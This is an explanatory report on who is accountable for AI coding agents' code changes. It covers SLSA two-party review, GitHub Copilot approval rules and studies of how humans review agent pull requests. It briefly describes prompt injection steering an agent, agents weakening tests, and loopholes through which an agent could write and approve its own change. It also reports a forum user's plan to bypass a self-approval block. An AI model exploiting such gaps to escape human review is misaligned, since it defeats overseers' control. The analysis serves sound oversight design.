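A follow-up study, *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]*, separates human involvement from accountability. Hora, Robbes and Zacchiroli (2026) examined 2,000 repositories and 36 well-known projects and organisations, and found 281 policies. Of these, 67.3 percent require a high level of human involvement, such as reviewing, testing or understanding the code, but only 43.4 percent explicitly make the contributor accountable for it. The rest are silent on accountability rather than expressly waiving it. A few policies ask for much less involvement. For instance, gemini-voyager tells contributors that they need not fully understand every line an agent generates.

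In this larger sample, 83.3 percent of policies permit or encourage AI use in code. The rise from 78 percent may not reflect a trend, because the researchers changed both the sample and the categories. *You can contribute if you* (2026) shows how much these choices affect the results. It puts the share of permissive policies among the original 118 at 69 percent. In a separate list of 106 projects that a community compiled around the debate on AI contributions, 36 percent prohibited any AI use.

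Open-source projects also have limited ways to hold anyone liable. In the policies, Hora and colleagues counted 188 countermeasures against low-quality AI contributions. Nearly half involved closing the pull request, often with little or no review, and another fifth involved banning or blocking the user. These measures protect the maintainers' time, but they don't repair code already merged. A company has more power over Ruth than a project has over a volunteer because it can assign her the repair as part of her job.

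### What reviewers ask for

In *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) asked code reviewers what they want from an AI-authored pull request, meaning one the reviewer perceives as substantially produced by AI. They recruited reviewers through LinkedIn and through email addresses from open-source repositories, some with known agent activity, and analysed 239 responses from 31 countries. About 78 percent of respondents had reviewed at least ten such pull requests, and almost half had reviewed more than forty. The questionnaire combined fixed options with open questions, and two researchers coded the free-text answers.

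Many reviewers wanted to know who would own the code after the merge. When asked about stricter conditions for starting a review, 41.8 percent said they required evidence that a known human would maintain the code, and 32.2 percent looked for an explicit statement of ownership. Passing tests (66.5 percent) and a clear description (56.9 percent) were more common conditions. One respondent no longer treated a mostly generated change as ready for review if no human could explain or maintain it. Only 19.2 percent said they applied the same criteria regardless of the author.

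Respondents rated ten signs that a newcomer's AI-authored contribution was credible. Only 21.3 percent gave much weight to a stated intention to contribute more or become a maintainer, while 82.4 percent gave much weight to a professional response to initial feedback. Reviewers can observe that response before they merge anything, but they cannot know then whether the contributor will stay involved.

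Survey respondents also rated how willing they would be to accept eight types of change from a human and from an AI without further explanation, provided the change had passed its automated tests. The gap was widest for refactoring, which reorganises code without changing what it does. About 52 percent were likely to accept a human's refactoring, compared with about 20 percent for an AI's. This gap probably overstates the effect of authorship, because the question about human work always came first and the question about AI work put more emphasis on the need for a human explanation.

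Rahman and colleagues call the underlying problem reviewability debt. A pull request creates this debt when it looks complete but its purpose, scope, testing or ownership is unresolved, so the reviewer has to do the missing work. If Ruth submits the agent's timeout change without checking how many connections the database allows, Omar has to check before he can start his review. Reviewability debt takes up the reviewer's time immediately, whereas technical debt, which comes from shortcuts that make software harder to change later, may cause no problems for years.

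The term is useful, but the researchers derived it from what people said about their work and didn't measure the debt in hours or defects. People may describe themselves as more careful or welcoming than they are. Only 12.6 percent said they would close a newcomer's pull request that looked like unmodified AI output, although closing pull requests is the most common countermeasure in written policies. To explain the difference, the researchers suggest that projects with heavy review loads may need stricter rules than individual reviewers prefer, or that some respondents gave the more socially acceptable answer. The sample also favours people active in mature open-source projects who chose to take part. The survey is good evidence that experienced reviewers want a responsible human behind a change, but weaker evidence that they insist on one when the review queue is long.

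### Amazon's disputed sign-off rule

In March 2026 the Financial Times reported that Amazon had moved some of this responsibility to more senior engineers, who would have to sign off on AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level engineers in the retail business. Ars Technica's *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes* (2026), which carried the report, quotes a briefing note for an engineering meeting about recent outages. The note described a "trend of incidents" with a "high blast radius", meaning that each affected a large part of the business, and listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors.

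Amazon disputed this account. According to *'Proceed with caution'* (Rogelberg, 2026) in Fortune, the company said that junior and mid-level engineers did not need senior approval for AI-assisted changes, that only one of the incidents discussed at the meeting was related to AI, and that none involved code written by AI. Another Fortune article (2026) reported that four severe incidents had hit the retail website in one week. Citing the Financial Times, it added that an internal document had initially named AI-assisted changes as a factor, before someone deleted the reference.

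The two accounts of the rule conflict, and some later commentary does not mention this. *Governing AI Agents*, a comment from Wharton's Accountable AI Lab, presents the additional senior reviews as fact. The accounts could be reconciled if a manager announced or proposed the rule but the company did not adopt it. Without better evidence, Amazon is not a confirmed example of a company that required senior sign-off.

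Wharton also quotes Amazon's explanation of the one incident it connected to AI, in which an engineer acted on "inaccurate advice that an AI agent inferred from an outdated internal wiki". The reported rule might not have covered this case, since it's unclear whether a change counts as AI-assisted when a person makes it on an agent's advice. The explanation focuses on the engineer, although someone else may have been responsible for keeping the wiki current or for letting the agent rely on it. Amazon had already attributed a December 2025 outage to user error, and Last Week in AWS's opinion piece *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)* then accused the company of sacrificing its engineers' reputations to protect its AI tool.

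A senior sign-off rule, whether or not Amazon adopted one, would name somebody who neither wrote the change nor asked for it. A senior engineer who knows about the connection limit that Ruth and her agent missed could prevent the outage, but only with enough time to examine the change and the authority to reject it. The rule makes the engineer liable for every such change, even if forty arrive in an afternoon.

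## How many people have approved an agent's change?

In practice, a hosting service enforces two-person review by counting approvals and blocking the merge until there are enough, because it cannot check whether a senior engineer understood the change. When Ruth writes the timeout change herself and Omar approves it, two people have agreed to it. When an agent writes it, somebody has to decide whether the agent counts toward the two, and whether Ruth still does.

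### SLSA's rule for two people

SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) contains a precise version of the rule. Version 1.2 of the specification, released in November (SLSA, 2025), introduced a Source Track, a set of requirements for how an organisation writes, reviews and stores its code. Its first three levels cover version control, a reliable history and continuous enforcement of the organisation's own technical rules. Level 4 adds two-party review, so that nobody can change the software alone.

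SLSA's *Supply chain threats* explains why the rule counts people. Source code should reflect its producer's intent, but an organisation's intent is hard to define, so SLSA approximates it as approval from two authorised representatives.

Level 4 accepts either an uploader and a reviewer or two reviewers, as long as both are trusted persons. SLSA defines trusted persons as humans whom the organisation has authorised to propose and approve changes. According to an older SLSA page on threats, a change needs one approval if its proposer is trusted and two otherwise. If a volunteer from outside the company proposed the new timeout, both Ruth and Omar would have to approve it.

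Both people must agree to the final revision so that an attacker can't get a harmless proposal approved and then replace it with a bad one. The threat analysis in version 1.2 of SLSA recommends that the platform cancel approvals whenever the proposal changes. With an agent, an approval can become outdated even without an attacker. Suppose Omar approves the change to thirty seconds, then Ruth asks the agent to add two retries, and the agent pushes a commit that Omar has never seen. Approvals also apply to only one repository and branch, so if the agent copies the change to an older release of the order service, two people must agree again.

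The final-revision rule becomes harder to follow as the number of changes grows. In an example from SLSA, a team tries to merge sixty proposals an hour, so the main branch changes every minute and a reviewer has only one minute to examine a proposal against the current code. SLSA suggests a merge train, a buffer branch that collects approved changes and merges them together later. Nobody has approved the combined revision, so the platform must attest that it contains the approved changes and nothing else.

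Two-party review was controversial among SLSA's contributors, who at first deferred it. In a post about a working meeting on the Source Track, three of them argued for including it because it was the strongest control against many kinds of source code tampering. According to the post, they made it the highest level so that projects with a single maintainer could still reach the three lower levels. A project whose single maintainer runs five coding agents still has only one trusted person.

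### Could an agent be a trusted robot?

SLSA's permanent exception for a "trusted robot" applies only if the organisation has authorised the robot to act in explicitly defined contexts and no single person can influence its identity or codebase. SLSA's examples include Dependabot and bots that move code between repositories.

An earlier SLSA working draft, from when version 1.0 was current, defined the robot more loosely. It required only "an authentic identity" and the organisation's authorisation to propose or approve changes. Copilot would have met that definition easily, since it has its own identity and GitHub signs its commits. The final version no longer mentions approving changes, restricts the robot to defined contexts, and adds the condition about unilateral influence.

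Another early SLSA draft suggests why an exception seemed safe. It recommended that exempt robots run only software built by a hardened process from source code that met the highest source level at the time, which required two people to review every change. Two people would therefore have reviewed the robot's code and, indirectly, whatever the robot did. This reasoning works for a program whose code largely determines its output. But two people could review every line of a coding agent's program without learning what it will write when Ruth gives it a task.

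Whether an agent meets the final definition depends on what counts as its codebase. An agent on Ruth's laptop doesn't meet it under any reading, because she can change the program and its settings. The case for Copilot is stronger, since Ruth can't change GitHub's software or the model behind it. But the task she gives Copilot determines what it changes, much as source code does for an ordinary bot. If she tells it to raise the timeout to thirty seconds, it only carries out her decision. Exempting Copilot would let her make almost any change alone, which Level 4 is meant to prevent.

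People can be influenced too. Ruth's manager might have told her to raise the timeout, and SLSA would still count her as a trusted person. But Ruth can refuse, or ask about the connection limit, and her manager cannot replace her with a more compliant copy. An agent may also refuse a task, but the requester can then reword it or start a new session as often as she likes, without telling Omar.

People other than the requester can also influence an agent's change, because the agent may treat text it reads as an instruction. An attacker can plant such text deliberately, which is called prompt injection. The error message that starts Ruth's night-time routine might include something a customer typed into an order form. Since August 2025, Copilot has acted only on pull request comments that mention it and come from someone with write access to the repository, according to GitHub's *Copilot coding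 agent* (2025). That keeps strangers from directing it through comments, but it still has to read code, documentation and command output.

Dependabot is also open to outside influence. The publishers of outside software decide what a new release contains, so a malicious release could reach the company through Dependabot even if Dependabot's own code is intact. But Dependabot only changes which version of a package the software uses, and text in a release note won't make it rewrite the payments code. A general coding agent can edit any file it has access to, so an exception for it covers far more.

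A company could build an agent that comes closer to the definition, such as one that corrects spelling in the documentation every night. Two people would approve its fixed task, and it would have no access to other files and no outside text to read. Even so, SLSA warns about this kind of exception. If a company exempts documentation files from review, an attacker can submit a malicious program named `help.md`, and somebody may later run it.

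The threat analysis goes further and recommends two-person review for changes made by robots, "ignoring the robot". This is hard to reconcile with the exception allowed by the requirements in the same version. An organisation could use the exception and meet the written requirements of Level 4 while remaining open to an attack that the specification describes. It is safer not to count a general coding agent as one of the two people.

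### GitHub's rule for the requester

GitHub's *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows* (2026) compares Copilot to an outside contributor in an open-source project, so automated workflows wait for a person's permission by default. SLSA would require two approvals for an outsider's change, but GitHub, which does not use SLSA's categories, keeps the required number the same and does not count approval from the person who requested the change.

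GitHub has changed the wording of this rule several times. In July 2025, GitHub's *Reviewing a pull request created by Copilot* told users that they "won't be able to approve" a pull request they had started by assigning an issue to Copilot. By the end of that month they could approve it, but the approval did not count. By May 2026 GitHub had extended the rule from users who assign an issue to Copilot to anyone who asks it to create a pull request.

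In the shorter version from September 2026, GitHub tells the reader that "your approval of a Copilot pull request won't count" and that another reviewer must approve. It no longer mentions who asked for the work. The rule itself has probably not changed, even though the new wording, taken literally, would disqualify every reader, including the other reviewer. GitHub is addressing the person whose review Copilot requests when it finishes a task, who would normally be the person who asked for the work.

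Since June 2026, GitHub has also treated the requester as an author in searches, so a search for Ruth's pull requests includes those that Copilot opened at her direction (*Copilot-authored pull requests now included in author searches*, 2026). If Ruth also counts as the author for the purpose of review, she and Omar resemble SLSA's uploader and reviewer. But unlike an uploader who wrote the change, Ruth may not have seen the code.

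The rule doesn't cover reviewers who give Copilot instructions of their own. Suppose Omar thinks thirty seconds is too long and writes a comment telling Copilot to use twenty. Copilot pushes a new commit and Omar approves it. He has both chosen the number and approved it, and Ruth may never have seen it. If Ruth had written the code herself, she would have had to type the twenty or accept it. GitHub lets anyone with write access direct Copilot like this, but its documentation excludes only the approval of the person who asked for the pull request. The optional rule that someone other than the last person to push must approve may not help, because Copilot made the last push.

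### Five set-ups with one required approval

Suppose the shop's repository requires one approval and no administrator bypasses that requirement. The table first counts the people who must have approved the finished change, then everyone who took part in this change, including the requester.

| Set-up | Whose approval is enough | People who approved the finished change | People who took part | Two trusted persons under SLSA? |
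|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent commits under Ruth's account | Omar's | 1 | 2 | Yes on paper, with Ruth as uploader |
| The agent has its own identity and GitHub excludes Ruth | Omar's | 1 | 2 | Only if Ruth counts as uploader |
| The agent uses a general bot account and Ruth approves | Ruth's | 1 | 1 | No |
| The agent runs on a schedule and Omar approves | Omar's | 1 | 1 | No |
| An agent writes the change and a model approves it | The model's | 0 | 1, or 0 if the agent runs on a schedule | No |

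When the agent works under Ruth's account, GitHub's ordinary rules apply. The author of a pull request cannot approve it, so Omar has to, and GitHub treats the upload from Ruth's account as her agreement to the code.

When Copilot uses a separate identity, the numbers are the same and the record is more accurate, but the case for Level 4 is weaker because the uploader is no longer a human. A company that cares only about meeting the required count would do better to let its agents use their requesters' accounts. This is a flaw in applying the rule mechanically, since the same two people did the same things in both cases.

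The general bot account, which many companies have for their scripts, is the weakest of the arrangements with a human approver. If Ruth starts an agent with the bot's credentials, the bot is both the author and the last to push, so Ruth looks like an independent reviewer. GitHub's documented exclusion applies to people who ask Copilot for a pull request, but GitHub may have no record of who started a different agent.

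Before coding agents were common, the original SLSA requirements already obliged the platform to recognise when one person uploaded a change under one identity and reviewed it under another. A later draft told organisations that discovered such duplicate accounts to correct the situation, for example by revoking the extra accounts' privileges and reviewing past changes again. Version 1.2 leaves this clause out of the two-party requirement, but its threat analysis still warns that someone who controls a robot account as well as their own can upload a change with one and approve it with the other. The organisation must keep track of everyone who controls both, and it can bar bots from contributing or require more human reviews of bots' changes.

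For the scheduled agent, the number of people who have approved a change depends on the product. With a Copilot automation or an Anthropic routine, Ruth cannot approve her own agent's pull request, so Omar has to. Only he has considered this particular change, because Ruth wrote the standing task months ago. If a home-made schedule uses the general bot account, though, Ruth could approve the change her own task produced.

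The last row became possible on GitHub in September 2026. GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) announces a setting, off by default, that lets administrators count Copilot's approval toward the required number. The announcement doesn't specify whether this applies to pull requests that Copilot wrote. GitHub's coding agent cannot approve its own work, but that restriction may not cover the separate review feature. The question of self-approval doesn't arise if another company's agent wrote the change. A person may still have to press the merge button, but doing so doesn't mean they agreed to the code.

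### Making the count work

The simplest fix is to require two human approvals for any change by an agent. Under the general bot account, Ruth and Omar would then both have to approve, which satisfies SLSA's option of two reviewers. The rule has to specify that the approvals are human, because otherwise approvals from Ruth and a model would be enough.

The same repair requires more people when Copilot makes the change. Ruth's approval doesn't count, so the company needs approvals from Omar and a third person, although SLSA would accept Ruth and Omar if both had reviewed the change. A company with only two developers could not merge anything this way. It could instead keep GitHub's requirement at one and add an automated check that passes only when Ruth has also approved the latest revision, even though GitHub doesn't count her approval. SLSA allows organisations to enforce their own rules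 like this and publish the result in an attestation, under a name that starts with `ORG_SOURCE_`.

The approval gate in OpenFab, the experimental code-generation project, is more flexible because a team can set how many members of a group must approve a change. A team could require one approval out of five for a spelling correction and three out of five for a change to payments. According to TODO Group (2026), the gate also prevents anyone from merging their own work. The team would still have to exclude approvals from people who can steer the agent, or match them with approvals from independent reviewers.

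None of these rules can establish that the people they count have read the change. SLSA lists "rubber stamping", approval without review, as a threat it does not currently address. It also does not address harmful changes that look harmless to an attentive reviewer. Level 4 requires the platform to show reviewers clearly what a proposal would change, but this cannot ensure that they look at it.

An approval's timestamp can show, at most, that the review was too short. If Omar approves forty changed files twenty seconds after the pull request opens, he almost certainly did not read them.

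## Do human reviewers examine what agents propose?

A reviewer who approves forty files in twenty seconds can't have read them closely, but one who approves a change after two hours may have spent that time studying it or doing something else. Researchers therefore look for other evidence of attention, mainly the comments that reviewers leave on pull requests, which anyone can read in GitHub's public repositories.

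### Most agent pull requests draw no comments

*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) examined 33,596 pull requests that coding agents opened in repositories with at least 100 stars, GitHub's measure of popularity. The sample came from AIDev, a public dataset of more than 932,000 pull requests that records whether each author was a person or an agent.

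Of these pull requests, 61.4 percent had no recorded review. Among the 12,975 that had one, AI agents were the only reviewers in 58.8 percent, people were the only reviewers in 10.1 percent, and both took part in 31.1 percent. In total, 84 percent of the pull requests had either no recorded review or only AI reviewers, and so no visible human participation. Later papers sometimes mistakenly cite 61.4 percent as the share without human review.

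A reviewer may read a pull request carefully without commenting on it. If Omar studies the timeout change for an hour and approves it without writing anything, Duma and colleagues count it as unreviewed, because their data could not distinguish it from a change that nobody opened. They count it as reviewed if he writes "lgtm" ("looks good to me") without reading a line.

### The same repositories treat people's work much the same way

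The 61.4 percent figure could mean that reviewers neglect agents' work. To check this, Duma and colleagues compared pull requests from agents and people in the repositories where their data contained both. The last two rows of this table combine their counts into shares of all pull requests.

| | Agents, all repositories | Agents, shared repositories | People, shared repositories |
|---|---|---|---|
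| Pull requests | 33,596 | 9,616 | 5,574 |
| No recorded review | 61.4% | 28.9% | 34.5% |
| Review by AI only | 22.7% | 41.0% | 34.7% |
| Any human participation | 15.9% | 30.1% | 30.8% |

In the shared repositories, agents' pull requests were slightly more likely than people's to get some kind of review, and human participation was almost equal. The headline figure differs so much because most of the agents' pull requests were in other repositories. Subtracting the shared repositories leaves 23,980 agent pull requests, of which 74.4 percent had no review and about 10 percent had any human participation.

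Duma and colleagues don't describe those other repositories separately. Some may belong to a single developer who runs an agent and has no colleague to ask for a review, and that developer's own code would probably go unreviewed too. So whether a person comments seems to depend more on the project than on whether an agent wrote the change. Even in the shared repositories, about seven in ten human pull requests had no visible human reviewer. Many open-source projects were therefore not practising two-person review in any way that left a record.

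The comparison doesn't adjust for the size or difficulty of the changes, so equal participation could still mean less scrutiny if the agents' changes were harder to check. Some pull requests in the human group may also be agents' work. The researchers removed 1,044 that showed signs of automation, but they could not detect an agent that worked under a developer's account and left no trace. Any agent pull requests still in the human group would make the two groups look more alike than they are.

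### Some of the comments are orders

In the shared repositories, about 26 percent of human comments on agents' pull requests were commands to an agent, such as a request to fix a style error, compared with 1.6 percent on people's pull requests. The researchers sorted the comments with rules that matched an agent's name next to a verb such as "fix" or "run". When they checked 800 comments by hand, they found that the rules had sorted 96.5 percent correctly.

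A reviewer's command to an agent doesn't show whether the reviewer read the change carefully. Omar has to understand the timeout change before he can usefully tell the agent to try twenty seconds, but he can paste in the name of a failed test and tell the agent to fix it without looking at the code. The remaining human comments are no better evidence of scrutiny, because Duma and colleagues put detailed criticism in the same category as "thanks" and "lgtm".

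*Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) analysed 278,790 conversations attached to specific lines of code in 300 GitHub projects. When human reviewers discussed code, they exchanged 11.8 percent more rounds of comments if an agent had generated it than if a person had written it. They may have been more thorough, or the agent may have needed repeated feedback. Only 6,519 of the conversations were human reviews of agents' code, compared with 116,874 of people's code. The analysis also leaves out code that nobody commented on, so a project could discuss a few agent changes at length and merge the rest without any discussion.

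That would also fit two results in *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026). On average, projects merged agents' pull requests faster than people's, but pull requests from four of the five agents studied received more comments. Comment totals can overstate human review, though, because AI agents also write comments. In the shared repositories that Duma and colleagues examined, AI agents wrote 72 percent of the comments on agents' pull requests.

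### Merged without visible discussion

*Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues, 2026) reports a manual review of 717 agent pull requests, 364 merged and 353 rejected. Two people independently classified each one. Of the merged pull requests, 79.1 percent had no visible feedback loop, meaning that the agent had not revised its work at a reviewer's request and no reviewer had added a correction. Reviewers intervened in 15.4 percent, half of the time by giving feedback and half by committing changes themselves. The other 5.5 percent were unclear.

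These shares varied greatly between agents. Reviewers intervened in 29 of 49 merged pull requests by Copilot, but in only one of 167 by OpenAI's Codex. Peralta and colleagues attribute this partly to differences between projects, some of which have stricter checks and routinely ask for revisions. Developers may also correct Codex's work before they open the pull request, and those corrections would not appear in the review record.

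A reviewer who examines a change and finds nothing wrong may merge it without feedback, but the sample may also include changes that no human read. Peralta and colleagues describe their pull requests as human-reviewed after removing those with comments only from bots. This step removed none of the 2,834 merged Codex pull requests, and it probably left in pull requests with no comments at all. Rejections often came without feedback too, and the annotators could find no reason for a third of them.

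*On Autopilot?* (2026) found that projects approved pull requests combining human and AI work faster, and with less scrutiny, when they came from developers with little ownership of the code than when they came from core members. The pattern was the opposite for purely human work. Of the merged pull requests that combined human and AI work, 79.0 percent had no review or comment from anyone except the contributor.

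### How often merged work needs a fix

If reviewers let more faults through in agents' work, that work should need repair more often. *Who Finishes the Job?* (Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett, 2026) followed 6,774 merged agent pull requests from repositories with at least 500 stars. Judging by the counts, Peralta and colleagues drew their merged sample from the same set, so the two studies are not independent.

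For each merged pull request, the researchers looked for a later one in the same repository that counted as a fix, changed at least one of the same files and was merged within 30 days. Many of these fixes repaired something unrelated, so two of the researchers checked 50 pairs by hand for direct fixes, and a language model checked about 4,700 more. When one researcher rechecked a sample, the model was right about 90 percent of the pairs it had labeled direct fixes.

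Over the same period, 3.68 percent of 2,012 agent merges needed a verified fix, compared with 2.34 percent of 4,063 human merges, a difference of about 13 per thousand. Within repositories that had both kinds, the odds of needing a fix were 1.62 times as high for agent merges, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.10 to 2.39, so the true difference could be slight or quite large.

The comparison ends in June 2025 and includes only four merges by the agent Cursor and no verified fix for Copilot. It therefore mostly describes early versions of Codex and another agent, Devin. Better models may have narrowed the gap since then. The count also omits faults that nobody noticed within 30 days and repairs made in other files.

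It is also unclear how much of the gap is due to review. Agents may make more mistakes, reviewers may miss more of them, or both. Fixes may also be more common because maintainers correct small faults they would otherwise have left alone, now that an agent can do the work in minutes. Of 263 verified fixes to agents' work, 69.6 percent came from the same agent and 27.4 percent from a person. "The same agent" means the same product, perhaps in a new session and at the request of a person who had found the fault.

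Takerngsaksiri and colleagues also looked for warning signs that a reviewer could have seen at the time of the merge. They compared time under review, number of commits, amount of rewriting after the first upload, and number of review comments and similar items. Overall, the merges that later needed a fix looked much like the others, with slightly less review time and fewer review items.

Within a single repository, however, and among pull requests that changed the same number of files, those with ten times as many commits had 6.1 times the odds of needing a fix. Those with ten times as many review items had 2.4 times the odds. This is probably because difficult changes take more attempts, attract more discussion and are still more likely to be wrong. Omar therefore can't treat a long discussion as a sign that the change is now safe.

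### A company that doubled its output

Open-source maintainers often work without pay and can ignore a pull request. A company can require its staff to review code, and its internal records are more complete. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, obtained the records of a mid-sized software company. In June 2025, its chief technology officer had set a target of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within twelve months.

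The researchers followed 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end, active developers were opening an average of 44.3 pull requests a month, 2.09 times the early 2025 average of 21.2. The company labelled about 90 percent of the new pull requests as AI-authored. AI probably did not cause the whole increase. The researchers' main estimate, based on changes within individual developers, is that AI multiplied the number of pull requests by 1.46.

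The number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold, partly because there were more developers, while the number of human reviewers grew only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer's load doubled. The share of pull requests with any human review fell from 89 to 68 percent, and the share with a written human comment fell from about 39 to 21 percent. The share approved without comment stayed at around half. The share with automated AI review rose from about 19 to 84 percent.

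The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while their silent approvals roughly doubled. A silent approval can still follow a careful reading, as in the open-source data, but reviewers with twice as many pull requests would have needed much more time to read them all as carefully as before.

Reviewers at this company gave agents' changes about as much visible attention as other changes, as in the repositories that Duma and colleagues matched. When He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same author in the same month and adjusted for size, those with the AI label were as likely as the others to get a human review. Since the target was announced, those with the label had received about 9 percent more human comments and taken about 20 percent longer to go from first human review to merge. The difficulty was the number of changes, which reduced the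 attention available for each.

The company kept up by putting fewer pull requests through written human review, which reduced overall waiting times. Late in the study, it began approving some pull requests automatically after an AI review. Among pull requests with a written human review, the slowest tenth took at least 63 hours from first commit to merge before the increase, 114 hours at the peak of the backlog, and about 73 hours in 2026.

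The study covered one company, which had unlimited budgets for AI tools and many new repositories. Output might grow less at a workplace with older code or a smaller budget. The records cover only activity on GitHub, so the researchers would not have seen Omar ask Ruth about the connection limit in person.

### What flat merge and revert rates can show

Even with less review, the company merged about the same share of its pull requests as before, and the share that were reverts (changes that undo an earlier change) fell slightly. A manager could take this as proof that the lost reviews were unnecessary.

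The merge rate is poor evidence for that, because it depends on the review itself. If Omar approves everything, the rate stays high however bad the code is. He et al. make the same objection to using the rate as a measure of quality. They call it essentially flat, although it gradually fell from 91 to 85 percent.

Reverts are more informative because they happen after the merge, but their number matters as well as their share. He and colleagues estimate that at the usage levels of April 2026, AI adoption multiplied each developer's pull requests by 1.8 and reverts by 1.4. The company therefore had more reverts to deal with, even though they made up a smaller share of the work. The number matters because each failure can affect customers, however many other changes succeed.

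Many faults never lead to a revert. Ruth's timeout change could run without trouble for weeks. When the order service failed in November, the on-call engineer might raise the connection limit or set the timeout to ten seconds, and neither fix would count as a revert. Undiscovered security holes and hard-to-maintain code don't appear in the figures either.

The researchers looked for some of these missing repairs. Bug-fix pull requests per developer grew 2.6 times, faster than pull requests in general, but the data doesn't show whether they repaired old code or new. In the week after an AI-authored pull request was merged, the developer behind it was 5.3 percentage points more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository than after other work, and 4.8 points more likely to open a new feature. The difference between these two increases is small enough to be chance, so these developers seem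 to have been busier in general.

Together, the figures are good evidence against a sudden collapse in quality. If written reviews alone had been stopping large numbers of obviously broken changes, reverts should have jumped when review coverage fell by nearly half. Perhaps written reviews had rarely caught such faults, or perhaps tests and AI reviewers now caught them instead. The second explanation needs better evidence than the company's figures. *From Human-Centric to Agentic Code Review* (2026) reports that, in a larger sample of 1.02 million reviewed pull requests from 207 GitHub projects, AI participation made review more efficient but not better.

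Flat rates also don't show whether review still spreads knowledge of the code. If Omar approves changes without reading them, he doesn't learn how the code has changed, and that may do no visible harm for months.

### Asking people to explain the change

Reviewers say they are stricter with AI. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) further analyses the survey of 239 practitioners, in which 61.1 percent said they required more evidence for AI-authored pull requests. If part of a change remained uncertain, 43.9 percent said they would block an AI-authored pull request, compared with 19.4 percent for a human-authored one. They also reported relying less on test coverage for AI-authored changes, which is sensible when an agent can weaken the tests.

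These answers describe what people believe they do. Rahman and colleagues also summarise an experiment by Singh and colleagues, who asked 385 developers to accept or reject revisions labelled as human or AI work. The label had no statistically supported effect on their decisions, but they accepted more incorrect revisions when the code was more complex. Reviewers may intend to be stricter with agents and still approve a complicated change they don't fully understand.

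Some people who build AI systems say they read little code. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, quote Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI: "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". They also found that code output in leading open-source AI projects had grown while human review comments per line had fallen. That ratio would also fall if agents wrote longer code, so it doesn't by itself show that reviewers had become less careful.

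Their remedy is a comprehension audit, in which an independent auditor selects a piece of work, which may consist of hundreds of commits, and questions the people responsible for it. They must answer without help from AI. Between them, they must thoroughly understand the design and how the implementation behaves, but they need not explain the inner workings of a model. If they fail, they must stop developing that work, and any release that depends on it must wait until they fix the problem. Repeated failures would suspend the whole unit's right to release.

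Bodkin and colleagues designed the audit for companies at the frontier of AI research, but a shop could ask Ruth and Omar similar questions, such as how many database connections slow queries can hold if the timeout is thirty seconds. GitHub doesn't require either of them to know the answer before a change is approved. People might also read changes more carefully if they expected such questions. Bodkin and colleagues cite a 1996 experiment by Mosier and colleagues, in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked more and deferred less to automation. But auditors would examine only a sample, and Omar would still need time to read the changes they might ask about.

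## Can a second model do the work of a second reviewer?

If Omar has no time to read every change, the shop could have a model review some of them and use GitHub's September 2026 preview to count Copilot's approval in place of his. Every Copilot review now includes an assessment of whether the pull request is ready to approve, but the assessment doesn't affect the merge unless administrators have turned approvals on.

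GitHub lets administrators control Copilot's approvals at three levels. An enterprise can keep them off everywhere or leave the choice to its organisations. An organisation can turn them on for all or some of its repositories. Within a repository, administrators can limit Copilot to certain file paths, so the shop could let it approve documentation and leave the payments code to people. If somebody pushes a new commit after Copilot approves, GitHub dismisses the approval and Copilot has to review the new version.

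Copilot can approve a pull request without looking at every file in it. According to GitHub, it skips log files, SVG images, and dependency files such as `package.json`, which lists the outside packages a project uses. If Ruth's agent raised the timeout and added a package in the same pull request, Copilot would not review the line that adds the package. GitHub advises customers to supplement Copilot's reviews with human review.

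### Copilot's approval of Copilot's work

In August 2026, GitHub extended automatic Copilot reviews to pull requests written by bots, provided the organisation agrees to pay for them. Pull requests from Copilot's own coding agent, which had received only a limited automatic review, now get a full one. The same update removed a limit of 300 files or 20,000 lines on the pull requests Copilot could review.

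Neither the preview announcement nor GitHub's documentation specifies whether Copilot may approve a pull request it wrote. In its description of the preview, GitHub compares Copilot's approval to a teammate's and lists no exception for Copilot's own work. GitHub requires "another reviewer" for Copilot's pull requests, but its wording doesn't require that reviewer to be a person. GitHub's ban on approving one's own pull requests might not prevent this either, because the reviewing feature has its own bot account, `copilot-pull-request-reviewer`, and a rule that compares accounts might treat it as a different user. In that case Ruth could ask Copilot for the new timeout, get Copilot's approval and merge the change before anyone had read it.

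In the forum thread *Automation to auto approve PRs blocked for cursor pull requests*, a user of the coding agent Cursor complained that a stricter rule stopped an automation from approving low-risk pull requests opened by other Cursor automations. The user considered creating a separate app with its own key to get around this. That might satisfy a check on account names, but Cursor would still both write and approve the change.

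### Why the reviewer's errors must differ from the author's

A second reviewer is useful only to the extent that it notices what the author missed. Let p be the chance that a change contains a fault, and q the chance that the reviewer would overlook a fault in that change. The correlation between the two, ρ (the Greek letter rho), is 0 if they are unrelated and higher if the reviewer tends to fail where the author does. The chance that a fault gets past both is:

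P = pq + ρ√(p(1−p)q(1−q))

This follows from the definition of correlation, which is the difference between P and pq, divided by the two standard deviations, √(p(1−p)) and √(q(1−q)).

If p and q are both 0.2, 20 percent of changes would ship a fault without review. An independent reviewer reduces this to 0.2 × 0.2, or 4 percent. If ρ is 0.5, the second term adds 0.5 × 0.16, or 8 percentage points, so 12 percent of changes ship a fault. This reviewer misses 60 percent of this author's faults, though it would miss only 20 percent if faults were spread evenly over all changes.

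A weaker reviewer can therefore be the better choice. If q is 0.5 and ρ is 0, only 10 percent of changes ship with a fault. But if ρ is 0.2, the figure rises to 14 percent, which is worse than the capable reviewer with correlated errors. A company needs to know both q and ρ to choose well, and product pages don't list either.

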